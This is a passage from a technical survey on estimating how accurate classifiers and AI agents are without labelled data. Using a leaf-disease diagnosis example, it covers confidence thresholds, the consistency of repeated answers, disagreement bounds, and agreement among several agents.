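Confidence-based methods have a related problem when a classifier is trained mostly on common classes. The classifier tends to be overconfident when it predicts those classes and underconfident when it predicts rare ones, so a single threshold suits neither. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, fit a separate ATC threshold for each predicted class. For example, the share of "scab" answers on the reference set with confidence above the scab threshold must equal the share of those answers that are right.

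Across three classification tasks, including skin-lesion images from seven outside datasets, using a separate threshold for each class reduced ATC's average error from 4.4 to 3.5 points. On a test set containing only the two rarest classes, class-specific versions of the methods reduced the error from 27.0 to 21.7 points, which is still too large to be of much use. The class-specific versions also need enough reference images in every class, so five black-rot leaves would be too few to set a black-rot threshold.

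### Why a high R-squared does not mean a small error

Suppose an agent's mean confidence is 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 on three test sets, and its accuracy is 30%, 50% and 70%. The three points lie exactly on the line

$$\text{accuracy} = 4 \times \text{mean confidence} - 2.9,$$

so R-squared is 1. Yet an assessor who read mean confidence as accuracy would be wrong by 50, 35 and 20 points. The score is informative only to someone who knows the line, and finding the line requires test sets with labels. This is even clearer for the nuclear norm, where a score of 0.8 does not mean 80% accuracy.

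An assessor can make several labelled sets from one by blurring or darkening the reference images to different degrees, because a darkened scab leaf still has scab. Deng and colleagues fitted their lines to artificially damaged images. Real-world test sets then fell close to the line when scored with the nuclear norm, but with ATC and DoC, sketches and ObjectNet, a set of photographs designed to avoid common biases, fell away from it. *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (Yoo, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) also used images damaged to varying degrees to evaluate its estimates for models that locate objects in photographs.

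A line fitted on one kind of shift may not hold for another. Garg and colleagues fitted one for DoC using familiar kinds of animal, then applied it to kinds the classifier had not seen in training. The line reduced DoC's average error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC's average error was 10.2 points without one.

Even with the right line, the accuracy estimate for a single folder will have some error. If accuracy varies between test sets with a standard deviation of 20 points, the typical error is about 2.5 points at an R-squared of 0.984 and about 7.4 points at 0.863. Both error figures apply only to folders that resemble the sets used to fit the line.

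Studies that report errors in percentage points are therefore more useful to an assessor. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on 18 combinations of dataset and shift. The mean error was 12.3 points for average confidence, 12.7 for DoC, 13.8 for importance reweighting and 8.5 for ATC. ATC's error ranged from 2.5 points on natural variants of ImageNet to 19.5 on damaged versions of the small photographs in CIFAR-100.

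Their own method had an average error of 6.5 points. It combines the classifier's probabilities with those of CLIP, measures how well the classifier agrees with the combination, and applies a threshold as ATC does. When they replaced CLIP with random probabilities, the error rose only to 8.1 points, still slightly below ATC's. Much of the method's accuracy therefore seems to come from the threshold and the classifier's own output rather than from CLIP.

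An estimator's error also depends on which models it is tested on. On natural variants of the CIFAR-10 photographs, ATC's estimates were off by an average of 3.0 points in experiments by Garg and colleagues and 12.0 points in those by Li, Zhao and colleagues. The later study included models saved at different stages of training, which may explain part of the difference. Neither result shows how large the error would be for a prompted agent.

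### Monitoring a deployed detector

Engineers who run a model for months need to know when its accuracy falls, often before any labels arrive. They commonly watch for changes in the incoming data, but Leest and colleagues note that the size of a change is only weakly related to how much performance the model loses.

Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, tested error-rate estimators on detectors that separate real targets from reflections off the sea. They used 71 groups of recordings made at hourly intervals in different sea conditions. They trained eight detectors, each on one group, and estimated how often each would be wrong on the other 70.

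| Estimator | Average error, two classes (points) | Average error, five classes (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.2 | 38.3 |
| DoC | 31.5 | 35.1 |
| ATC | 27.1 | 31.8 |
| Matching to known class proportions | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| The same, with a threshold | 2.2 | 6.2 |

These averages weight each band of true error rates equally, so a few recordings on which a detector failed badly count as much as many on which it did well. An ordinary average would probably be lower for the confidence-based methods. But these methods greatly underestimated the error on the recordings where the detector failed badly, which are the ones that monitoring needs to catch.

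Zang and colleagues prove why average confidence gives such optimistic estimates of accuracy. It scores the detector's probabilities against the detector's own answers, and no other set of labels would give a lower estimated error. A detector that confidently calls every echo a wave therefore appears almost perfect.

Their alternative compares the probabilities with a pool of labels in known class proportions. It pairs each answer with one label from the pool so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. The mismatch for a pair is small if the detector gave that label a high probability, and nearly 1 if it considered the label unlikely. The average mismatch is the estimated error rate.

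In the ten-leaf log, for example, the agent answered scab six times, rust twice and healthy twice. Suppose a pathologist knows that two of the leaves have scab, three have rust, three are healthy and two have black rot, but not which is which. If the assessor divides each answer's remaining confidence equally among the other three classes, the lowest average mismatch from pairing the answers with the known classes is 0.45. This gives an estimated accuracy of 55%, much closer to the true 60% than the 88% from average confidence.

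The method depends on knowing the class proportions. Zang and colleagues assume these proportions stay the same as in training, which is reasonable for their recordings but less so for leaf disease. If a wet spring doubled the amount of scab, an agent that correctly reported the increase would appear to be making errors. The method also cannot detect that an agent has swapped two classes if it predicts them equally often.

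Manoharan, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative Consensus Score*, use another signal for detectors that draw boxes around objects in photographs. They alter each image slightly and measure how much the predicted boxes overlap across the versions. Their score agreed more than 90% of the time with standard measures that need labels, but it cannot be used for an agent that returns only a class, because there are no boxes to compare.

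### What remains usable with a class and a number

| Estimator | What it needs besides the new log | Usable with only a class and a stated number? |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | calibrated confidence on the new images | yes, but often far too high |
| DoC | a labelled reference set | yes, if confidence falls as much as accuracy |
| ATC | a labelled reference set and finely varying confidence | only if ties leave a suitable threshold |
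| Importance reweighting | a labelled reference set with enough answers at each stated value | yes, if each value keeps its accuracy |
| Nuclear norm | probabilities for every class, and several labelled sets to fit a line | not directly |
| Matching to class proportions | probabilities for every class, and the true class mix | approximately, by dividing the leftover confidence |

Deng and colleagues list the need for full probabilities as a limitation of their methods. An assessor could fill in the missing probabilities by dividing the leftover confidence equally among the other classes, as in the ten-leaf example, and then compute a nuclear norm. But if the agent almost always states 0.95, the norm will depend almost entirely on the number of answers in each class.

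For this kind of agent, DoC and importance reweighting are the most practical choices, and the assessor can test both before relying on them. The assessor darkens or blurs the reference images, runs the agent on them, and computes each estimate without using the altered images' labels. If the estimate stays near 80% while the true accuracy drops to 50%, the method cannot detect that kind of damage. If the estimate falls with the true accuracy, the assessor has some reason to use the method on dark or blurred photographs, but not on a new apple variety or an unfamiliar disease.

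## Reading one agent's repeated answers: what consistency shows and what it hides

An assessor can also test an agent by asking about the same leaf several times, each time changing something that should not affect the diagnosis. If the agent gives the leaf different classes, at least one of them is wrong. But it may also give the same wrong class every time, and several recent studies measure how often this happens. Most of them use text questions, so their figures are only a rough guide for photographs.

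### What to change between repeats

| What changes | Example for a leaf | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | the same prompt and photograph again | the agent must sample its replies with some randomness |
| Wording | "Which class fits this leaf?" for "Classify this leaf" | keep the class names the same |
| Order of the classes | scab first in one prompt, rust first in another | turn option letters back into class names before comparing |
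| Photograph | a slight crop, a small rotation or a second photograph of the leaf | keep every lesion in view and leave the colours alone |

The first row is a control. *Mutual Colormap Dependence* (2026), which tests whether recolouring biomedical images changes a model's answers, runs this control by making the same number of calls on the unchanged image. If the predicted class changes just as often when the wording and image stay the same, the changes come from random variation in the replies rather than from the new wording or image.

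Some kinds of rewording change an agent's answers much more often than others. In *PSF-Med* (2026), a test of medical vision-language models, swapping single words changed the fewest answers, and switching between asking whether a finding is present and whether it is absent changed the most. The difference between kinds of rewording was larger than the difference between most models. An assessor who uses only synonyms will therefore overestimate the agent's consistency.

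Measured consistency also depends on how many wordings are compared. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) asked three models about an object's colour in eight ways, such as "Identify the color of the {object}". On average, an alternative wording gave the same result as the original 93.9% of the time, but all eight wordings agreed in only 81.7% of cases.

Changing the order of the classes shows whether a class's position in the list affects the agent's answer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, shuffled the options of 48 difficult science questions. The majority answer had the same content across the different orders on only 35% of questions for gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and on 56% for the larger gpt-4.1. Both models chose option D too rarely, whatever it contained. If a leaf prompt always lists scab last, some of the agent's apparent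 consistency may come from the order of the list.

Harmless changes to a photograph are harder to find. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, point out that altering a natural image is only assumed to preserve its meaning. Recolouring is reasonable for a scan whose colours are a display choice, but in a photograph of a leaf it can remove evidence such as the orange of a rust spot. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026) adds random noise with a standard deviation of 20, which might hide small lesions. A pathologist should check a few of the altered photographs to confirm that a diagnosis is still possible.

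### How many repeats, and how to score them

*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) tested models on the same 625 images 31 times with the randomness setting at zero. GPT-4o's accuracy varied with a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points. Three open models gave identical results every time, but perfect consistency at that setting is a property of the software.

With randomness switched on, evaluators commonly collect eight to ten answers per image, but even ten give a noisy uncertainty score for any one image. *VLM-UQBench* (2026) drew two separate sets of ten answers to the same questions about photographs and correlated the resulting uncertainty scores. The lowest correlation was 0.72 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.52 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

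Nine answers for each of 4,000 leaves would take 36,000 calls. The assessor can first run every change on a random 400 leaves, which takes 3,600 calls and measures a change rate of 12% to within about three percentage points, and then apply the most disruptive changes to the whole folder.

Before scoring, a program has to treat "Black rot" and "black-rot" as the same class. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this by removing capitals and punctuation, then takes the share of ten answers that give the most common one. Other studies count matching pairs of answers or use entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are. With $p_k$ for the share of answers giving class $k$, and $n$ answers, the entropy score used by Zhang and colleagues in their study of financial questions is

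$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{-\sum_k p_k \log p_k}{\log n}.$$

The three scores give different values for the same four answers.

| How four answers divide | Share of the most common | Share of matching pairs | Entropy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 2, 1 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| all different | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

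A threshold of 0.8 therefore accepts only unanimous leaves on any of the three scales, if there are four answers per leaf.

The share of the most common answer is also biased upwards when there are few repeats, as Khanbayov and Kurban prove, because chance helps decide which answer is most common. If an agent in effect tosses a coin between rust and scab, its true share for either class is 0.5, but the expected share of the most common answer is 0.69 with four answers and 0.64 with eight. The share of matching pairs does not have this bias, and its expected value for this agent is 0.5 at any number of repeats.

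A refusal should count as a disagreement. Zhang and colleagues apply this rule to every reply that they cannot parse.

### What a changed answer proves

Suppose two prompts give different classes on a share $d$ of $n$ images, and each image has exactly one correct class. On each of those $dn$ images at most one of the two answers is right, so at least one is wrong. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the error rates under the two prompts, then

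$$e_1 n + e_2 n \;\geq\; dn, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{e_1 + e_2}{2} \;\geq\; \frac{d}{2}.$$

With $d = 0.12$ and 4,000 leaves, the two prompts give different classes for 480 leaves. The 8,000 answers therefore contain at least 480 errors, so the average error rate is at least 6%, and at least one prompt is wrong on 240 leaves or more. We can't tell from this bound which prompt is worse, because either one could be right on every leaf and the other wrong on all 480.

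The same reasoning applies to any number of repeats. Accuracy on a leaf is highest when the most common answer is the right one, so average accuracy cannot exceed the average share of the most common answer. If that share averages 0.9 across the folder, at least 10% of all the answers are wrong.

There is no matching upper limit on the error rate. At $d = 0.12$ the agent could be wrong on every leaf under both prompts, giving two different wrong classes on 480 leaves and the same wrong class twice on each of the rest. At $d = 0$ the lower bound is zero and the error rate can be anything from 0% to 100%, as it can for the agent that always answers "scab".

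An assessor can use the bound as an alarm. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) uses only counts of two graders' decisions on chatbot replies to show that at least one grader falls below a required accuracy. If the cooperative requires 95% accuracy under both wordings, any $d$ above 0.10 proves, without any labelled leaves, that at least one of them fails. Corrada-Emmanuel cautions that such an alarm may go off because the task has no proper answer key, since it shows only that no answer key would let all the classifiers meet the requirement. A leaf with both rust and scab has two defensible classes, so an agent that alternates between them has not clearly made a mistake.

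Published values of $d$ vary widely. *PSF-Med* reports that paraphrasing changed between 3.3% and 36.8% of answers, depending on the model, on one set of chest X-rays. Those figures imply average error rates of at least 1.7% and 18.4%.

Comparing the accuracy of two prompts can miss changes in individual answers. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), paraphrasing the question changed between 8% and 23% of the answers that four systems gave about pathology slides, but no system's accuracy changed measurably. About as many answers must have gone from wrong to right as from right to wrong. To see these changes, the assessor needs to compare the answers image by image.

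Taking the majority answer across several prompt wordings helps only partly. *PathLang* (2026), also on pathology images, found that combining up to nine prompts raised average accuracy, but most models still gave unstable answers across versions of the prompt.

### How many errors pass a consistency filter

Zhang and colleagues measured what remains after a filter removes inconsistent answers. They took 800 financial questions, mostly multiple-choice questions from professional exams, and altered each in up to ten ways, such as reordering the options, translating the question or adding irrelevant text. One model wrote three variants for each kind of change and another checked them. GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both since replaced by newer models, answered the originals and the variants. This produced 23,170 observations, each pairing a question with one kind of change.

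| | Observations | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 23,170 | 2,014 | 8.7% |
| Consistency of 0.8 or more | 20,792 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Consistency below 0.8 | 2,378 | 801 | 33.7% |

The filter cut the error rate by a third, from 8.7% to 5.8%, but it accepted nearly 90% of the observations, including 60% of all the errors. Zhang and colleagues report that in 77.7% of the errors that passed, the wrong answer was the same under every variant. They conclude that most of the remaining errors are fixed preferences for a wrong answer, which a stricter threshold would not remove.

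This result follows partly from how agreement is scored. The baseline and three variants make four answers, and on multiple-choice questions only four identical answers can reach 0.8. The published counts fit this exactly, since the 942 errors with identical answers equal the total accepted errors on the three multiple-choice sets (248, 317 and 377). The other 271 accepted errors match the number from the fourth set, where models calculated a figure and the researchers presumably scored agreement differently. So the 77.7% is almost certainly the share of accepted errors that came from multiple-choice questions. The scoring also explains much of why the results barely changed as the threshold rose from 0.6 to 1, since no multiple-choice answer can score between those values.

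The main finding still holds. On the multiple-choice sets, which most resemble a choice among four leaf classes, 942 of 1,687 errors (56%) were unanimous. Each score was based on only four answers, and more repeats would have produced disagreement in some of the unanimous cases. There are also far fewer than 23,170 independent cases, because each of the 800 questions appears many times.

The two models were both consistently wrong on 159 of 4,264 shared items, compared with about 45 shared errors expected if they had failed independently. The published comparison probably understates the overlap, because the expected figure seems to cover shared errors of any kind, and there were 282 of those. Some overlap is unsurprising, since a hard question is hard for both models. An assessor who checked one model's consistent answers against the other's would still have missed these errors whenever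 both chose the same wrong option.

### Self-agreement on hard questions

Ding's study used more repeats on harder questions. In a graduate course, 53 people each ran OpenAI models on overlapping sets of questions and collected 50 answers to each question, 265,000 in all. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and from AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers. Self-agreement, the share of the 50 answers that matched the most common one, was positively but loosely correlated with correctness in every case, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59 depending on the model and the test.

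The figures below are for the majority answers on GPQA.

| Model | Error rate, all questions | Share with self-agreement of 0.8 or more | Error rate among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 48% | 62% | 36% |
| gpt-4.1-mini, reasoning step by step | 42% | 59% | 28% |
| gpt-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% |

The largest model, gpt-4.1, gave the most consistent answers and gained least from the filter, which lowered its error rate by only four points. Someone choosing between the two larger models by consistency would have picked gpt-4.1, although gpt-4.1-mini was slightly more accurate.

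These are older models, and the participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions. Some GPQA answers appear to be mislabelled, which would make some correct answers look like confident errors. Ding repeated part of the comparison with recorded versions and again found that gpt-4.1 answered more consistently than gpt-4.1-mini at the same accuracy. A smaller test of three Claude models from 2025 and 2026, with ten answers to each of 48 questions, gave mixed results. Among high-agreement answers, Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong 36% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong 20% of the time.

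The 48% error rate on GPQA is of little use for predicting the error rate on leaf images, because most people get GPQA's questions wrong. The value of self-agreement differs greatly between models, even models from the same company, and this finding is more likely to transfer.

### Why wrong answers repeat

Repeating a question removes random errors but not a steady leaning towards the wrong class. Suppose an agent is shown a leaf with black rot and answers "scab" 70% of the time and "black rot" the other 30%. More repeats make the wrong class look more secure, because the probability of a wrong result rises from 0.70 for a single answer to 0.84 for the majority of five independent answers and 0.95 for the majority of fifteen.

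Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, estimated how much of the agreement on wrong answers such leanings explain. Using some of the runs in Ding's published data, they estimated how often a model chose each option on each question. They then simulated independent answers with those frequencies and compared the simulated agreement with the model's agreement in a run they had left out. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on wrong GPQA answers, and 59% to 78% on AIME. For five newer open models, tested under a single procedure, it reproduced nearly all of the agreement. This shows that strong agreement on a wrong answer needs no special explanation beyond a leaning, though the method can't show where the leaning comes from.

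Khanbayov and Kurban work out how large a share of an agent's repeated answers a class needs before it must be the right one. Suppose the most common wrong answer to a question never makes up more than $1/L$ of all the wrong answers. In the long run, a wrong class then cannot make up more than $1/L$ of the agent's answers, so any class with a larger share must be right. If errors on black-rot leaves were split evenly among the other three classes, $L$ would be 3 and a share above one third would be enough. If every such error were "scab", $L$ would be 1 and no level of agreement would prove the answer right. On charts that three vision-language models misread, the median $L$, which can only be measured with labels, was between 1.33 and 1.50, so the threshold was 67% to 75% in a typical case and higher in half of them.

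Reasoning before answering seems to lower $L$. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two sizes of the open model Qwen3, whose reasoning mode can be turned on or off without changing anything else about the model. Althoubi drew eight answers to each of 1,171 text questions and measured how often two wrong answers to the same question matched. In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched more often with reasoning on. On GPQA, the smaller model's wrong answers matched 77% of the time with reasoning and 65% without.

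Reasoning also made the models right more often. On average, the share of questions on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37% to 14%, and voting helped about as much as it did without reasoning, relative to the room for improvement. Turning reasoning on should therefore reduce errors overall but make a larger share of the remaining ones look consistent. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison on photographs.

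A different kind of consistency shows a similar pattern. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to produce something, such as an example of a medical concept, and then judge whether it was valid. The models that agreed with themselves more also reproduced more mistakes that physicians had confirmed. This is only a correlation across ten models, but it counts against letting an agent review its own leaf diagnoses and treating its approval as a second opinion.

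### Evidence from images

Vision-language models also repeat wrong answers about photographs. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in LVLMs with Semantic Gaussian Processes* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on CIFAR, a set of very small photographs of everyday things. In 4,058 cases the model gave the same answer at least ten times. The paper's own method, which needs training, correctly flagged 304 of these as wrong, so at least 7.5% were errors, and more if the method missed any.

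*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most current evidence. Its 544 questions are easy for people, and 58% come with an image. They form groups of four close variants, and each of 18 models answered every question six times. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. In 92.4% of groups, it was right on all four tries at all four variants. The corresponding figures for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite were 68.7% and 18.6%.

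Computing these scores requires labels, but they also show how much an assessor could learn from repetition alone. If one try fails, the probability that three more would also fail is the chance that all four fail divided by the chance that a single try fails.

| Model | One try fails | Four tries all fail | After one failure, three more also fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.2% | 2.1% | 95% |
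| Claude Fable 5.2 | 6.6% | 4.7% | 71% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3.2% | 2.1% | 66% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 25.2% | 14.6% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31.3% | 16.4% | 52% |

Asking GPT-6.2 Astra the same question again would almost never have produced both a right and a wrong answer, while asking the weakest model again would have done so about half the time. The wrong answers may have differed from each other, so some of these errors would still have shown up as inconsistency, though fewer would in a task with only four classes. The table combines results for text and images. Its error rates are higher than they would be on ordinary questions because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that had already made some model fail.

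Varying the question may reveal more than repeating it. The twelve best models each failed on only one of the four variants in 61% to 85% of the groups where they failed at all. The variants often have different correct answers, so an assessor without labels couldn't compare the model's answers directly. Khanbayov and Kurban tested the same idea while keeping the correct answer fixed, by drawing the same data as a chart in eight styles. For all three of their models, agreement across the eight drawings separated right answers from wrong ones better than agreement among eight answers about one drawing, and the majority answer across drawings was more accurate. For a leaf, a second photograph from another angle is close to a second drawing of the same data.

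More reasoning is unlikely to fix visual errors. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon, the share of groups it got entirely right fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical tasks but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones. Across all the models, about 73% of wrong answers came from misperceiving the image.

An agent can also be consistent because its answers depend little on the image, as *Consistent but Dangerous* found for chest X-rays. In the most extreme case, the model LLaVA-Rad changed its answer on 1.5% of questions from one dataset when the researchers reworded them. On 98.5% of the questions, its answer stayed the same both when the question was reworded and when the image was removed. It was 82.6% accurate, while answering "yes" to every question would have scored 81%.

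The no-image check described earlier can mislead when there are only four classes. An agent that guesses "scab" when it has no photograph will appear to ignore the image on every leaf it calls scab, including those it examined properly. Attaching a photograph of a different leaf is a useful second check. The X-ray study did this with five random replacements per question, and most of the answers that had stayed the same without the image also stayed the same after the swap.

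### Changes that should alter the answer

Harmless changes did not expose the agent that swaps the names "rust" and "scab", and they cannot expose any other misreading that is the same for every image. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, prove this and propose making changes that should alter the answer in a known way. If a chart's values double, for example, the reading should double too. Write $a$ for the correct answer, $\varphi$ for the change that the edit should make to it, and $e$ for the agent's systematic error. The agent's answers fit together, and the error stays hidden, exactly when

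$$e(\varphi(a)) = \varphi(e(a)).$$

For a harmless change, $\varphi$ leaves every answer as it is, so the two sides are always equal and no systematic error can show.

The edit has to suit the error. On 150 charts with six categories, swapping two category names exposed 5.3% of cases, while shifting every name by one place exposed 44.0%. The method needs the data behind a chart, and a photograph has no such data.

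For leaves, the simplest such edit is to paint out the lesions, which should change the answer to "healthy". An agent that always answers "scab" fails this test, but the agent that swaps "rust" and "scab" passes because it still calls a leaf without lesions healthy. To catch the swap, someone would have to turn rust lesions into convincing scab lesions, and anyone who knows scab well enough to do that could label the leaves instead.

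Asking opposite questions takes less work. *VisualOverload* (2025) asks models whether a picture shows day and then whether it shows night, and counts how often the two answers are consistent. Leading models did well on simple questions about a scene and much worse on harder ones, where some were close to guessing. An assessor could ask whether a leaf is healthy and, separately, whether it is diseased. An agent that says "yes" to both is wrong at least once, so the $d/2$ bound applies here too.

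### Using consistency to choose leaves for review

Consistency is still useful for deciding which leaves a person should examine. In the financial study, inconsistent answers were wrong 34% of the time and consistent ones 6%. If an agent's answers about 4,000 leaves followed the same pattern, about 410 leaves would be inconsistent, and about 138 of those would have the wrong class, compared with about 36 in a random 410. A pathologist with time for 50 leaves would find about 17 errors among the inconsistent ones and about four in a random selection. The pattern comes from text questions, so the advantage on leaves could be smaller or larger.

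The agent's stated confidence can improve the ranking. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared self-agreement, stated confidence and a combination of the two on text questions in science subjects. In every average it reports, the combination with the fewest samples separated right answers from wrong ones better than self-agreement alone with the most samples. Confidence is less useful for choosing the class. Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence, in 280 combinations of method, dataset and model, and none beat a simple majority vote after correction for the number of comparisons.

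The assessor can also save calls by stopping early on leaves where the first few answers agree. In Ding's data, such a rule used 60% fewer samples on average than drawing all 50, with the same error rate. The assessor can use the saved calls on leaves where the answers conflict. For those leaves, the log should record the competing classes as well as the score, because a pathologist who knows that the agent answered both rust and scab can look for the signs that distinguish them.

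## Comparing several agents on the same images

Asking one agent again cannot expose an error that it makes every time, but a second agent may get the same leaf right. The comparison helps less the more often the agents are wrong about the same leaves. If their errors are independent, each agent's accuracy can be calculated from how often they agree, but if they share errors, that calculation can be off by 20 percentage points.

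### Three agents with independent errors

Suppose three agents sort a folder of leaves into two classes, scab and healthy. Two of them give the same answer when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent and their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$, they agree on a share

$$a_{12} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

of the leaves. Now write $q = 2p - 1$, which is 1 for a perfect agent and 0 for one that tosses a coin. The equation becomes

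$$2a_{12} - 1 = q_1q_2.$$

The assessor can compute the left side without labels. One pair gives one equation with two unknowns, but three pairs give three equations with three unknowns, and the solution for the first agent is

$$q_1 = \sqrt{\frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}}.$$

If each agent is right 80% of the time, every pair agrees on 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68 of the leaves. Then $2a - 1$ is 0.36, $q$ is 0.6, and the formula returns the correct accuracy of 80%. The formula also works for agents with different accuracies. For example, pairwise agreements of 0.74, 0.66 and 0.62 give accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%.

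The same agreements also fit accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%, because two negative values of $q$ have the same product as two positive ones. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses this three-way solution to weigh rules of thumb that stand in for hand labels. The solution gives the size of each $q$ but not its sign, so the paper chooses the sign by assuming that the rules are better than chance on average. An assessor can usually assume the same of AI agents, but if three agents all swapped the two class names, the assessor would mistake their low accuracies for high ones.

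The formula also assumes that each agent is about equally accurate on both classes. Three agents that answer "scab" to everything agree on every leaf, so the formula gives them 100%, whatever the leaves have. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, avoid this by using the covariance between two agents' answers, coded as +1 and −1, in place of their agreement. For independent errors they prove that

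$$\text{cov}_{12} = (2\pi_1 - 1)(2\pi_2 - 1)(1 - b^2),$$

where $\pi$ is balanced accuracy, the average of an agent's accuracies on the two classes, and $b$ is the difference between the shares of the two classes. An agent that always answers "scab" has zero covariance with every other agent, so it no longer looks perfect.

The last factor is the same for every pair, so the assessor can rank the agents without knowing the class mix, but needs the mix to estimate their accuracy. If 90% of the leaves have scab, $b$ is 0.8 and the factor is 0.36. An assessor who assumed the classes were equally common would then estimate a balanced accuracy of 68% for agents whose true balanced accuracy is 80%.

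### Earlier estimators without labels

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates how often the people who compile patient records make mistakes when nobody knows the true answer. The method allows more than two classes. For leaves, it would begin by treating the majority answer as the correct class and computing each agent's error rates against it. It would then use those error rates to weight the agents' answers, estimate the correct classes again, and recompute the error rates, repeating these steps until the estimates stop changing. Parisi and colleagues warn that the result can be better than similar solutions without being the best overall, and offer their ranking as a better starting point than the majority answer.

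Later work relaxed some of these assumptions. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014) estimates accuracy separately for each of two classes. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2017) adds logical constraints between questions. For leaves, one constraint might be that a healthy leaf cannot have scab. The 2017 paper also describes parallel research on medical tests for diseases that no test detects perfectly. One method from that research assumes, like the three-agent formula, that the tests' results are independent once the true state is fixed.

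### When agents are wrong together

Suppose that all three agents are wrong together on 20% of the leaves, perhaps because an early infection looks healthy to every one of them. On the rest, each is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. Their true accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. Each pair agrees on all of the first group and on 82% of the second, so

$$a = 0.2 + 0.8 \times (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.856.$$

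Then $2a - 1$ is 0.712, its square root is 0.844, and the formula gives an accuracy of 92%. For 4,000 leaves, the assessor would expect about 310 errors per agent, but the actual number is 1,120.

The formula's 92% estimates how often each agent gives the answer the agents have in common. An answer key with the wrong class on the difficult fifth of the leaves and the right class on the rest would match each agent on 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 92% of leaves. The agents' agreement cannot show that the common answer is sometimes wrong.

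The missing quantity is easy to write down. For any two agents on a two-class task,

$$2a_{12} - 1 = q_1q_2 + 4c_{12},$$

where $c_{12}$ is the share of leaves that both agents get wrong, minus the share expected if their errors were independent. In the example, both are wrong on 20.8% of the leaves, and independence would predict 7.8%. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) makes the point that this correlation is an unknown in its own right, which the error rates do not determine. Three agents therefore supply three equations for six unknowns.

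The formula's error is different when only some of the agents are related. Suppose A, B and C are each right 80% of the time. A and B are built on the same model and agree on 90% of leaves, while C's errors are independent of theirs. The formula estimates the accuracy of A and B at 95% and that of C at 70%. An assessor who used these estimates to choose an agent would reject C, the only one whose errors are independent of the others'.

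A fourth agent helps in this second case. Four agents form six pairs, more than the four accuracies need, and if the errors are independent then

$$(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{34}-1) = (2a_{13}-1)(2a_{24}-1).$$

The equality fails if two agents make related errors. Parisi and colleagues prove more generally that a group of agents sharing a target other than the truth adds a second pattern to the covariances. But if all four agents share the same errors equally, every pair agrees equally often and the check passes. Adding agents can reveal a smaller group with shared errors, but not errors that every agent shares.

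### Disagreement as an estimate of error

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* that disagreement between models can estimate their error even when the models are far from independent. They trained pairs of image classifiers with the same design on the same photographs, changing only random choices such as the starting weights or the order of the training images. They then counted how often the two classifiers gave different answers on new, unlabelled images. By the $d/2$ bound from the discussion of repeated answers, two classifiers with an error rate of 10% could disagree on anything from 0% to 20% of images. In practice, the disagreement was close to the error rate. For these pairs, the error rate was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement, even when the classifiers were wrong more than half the time.

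Jiang and colleagues call this the Generalization Disagreement Equality. They prove that it holds on average if the whole collection of classifiers that such training could produce is calibrated. To see why, consider the leaves that 80% of the classifiers call scab and 20% call rust. If the collection is calibrated, 80% of those leaves have scab and 20% have rust.

- A classifier picked at random is right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so its error rate is 0.32.
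- Two classifiers picked at random agree with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so they disagree on 0.32.

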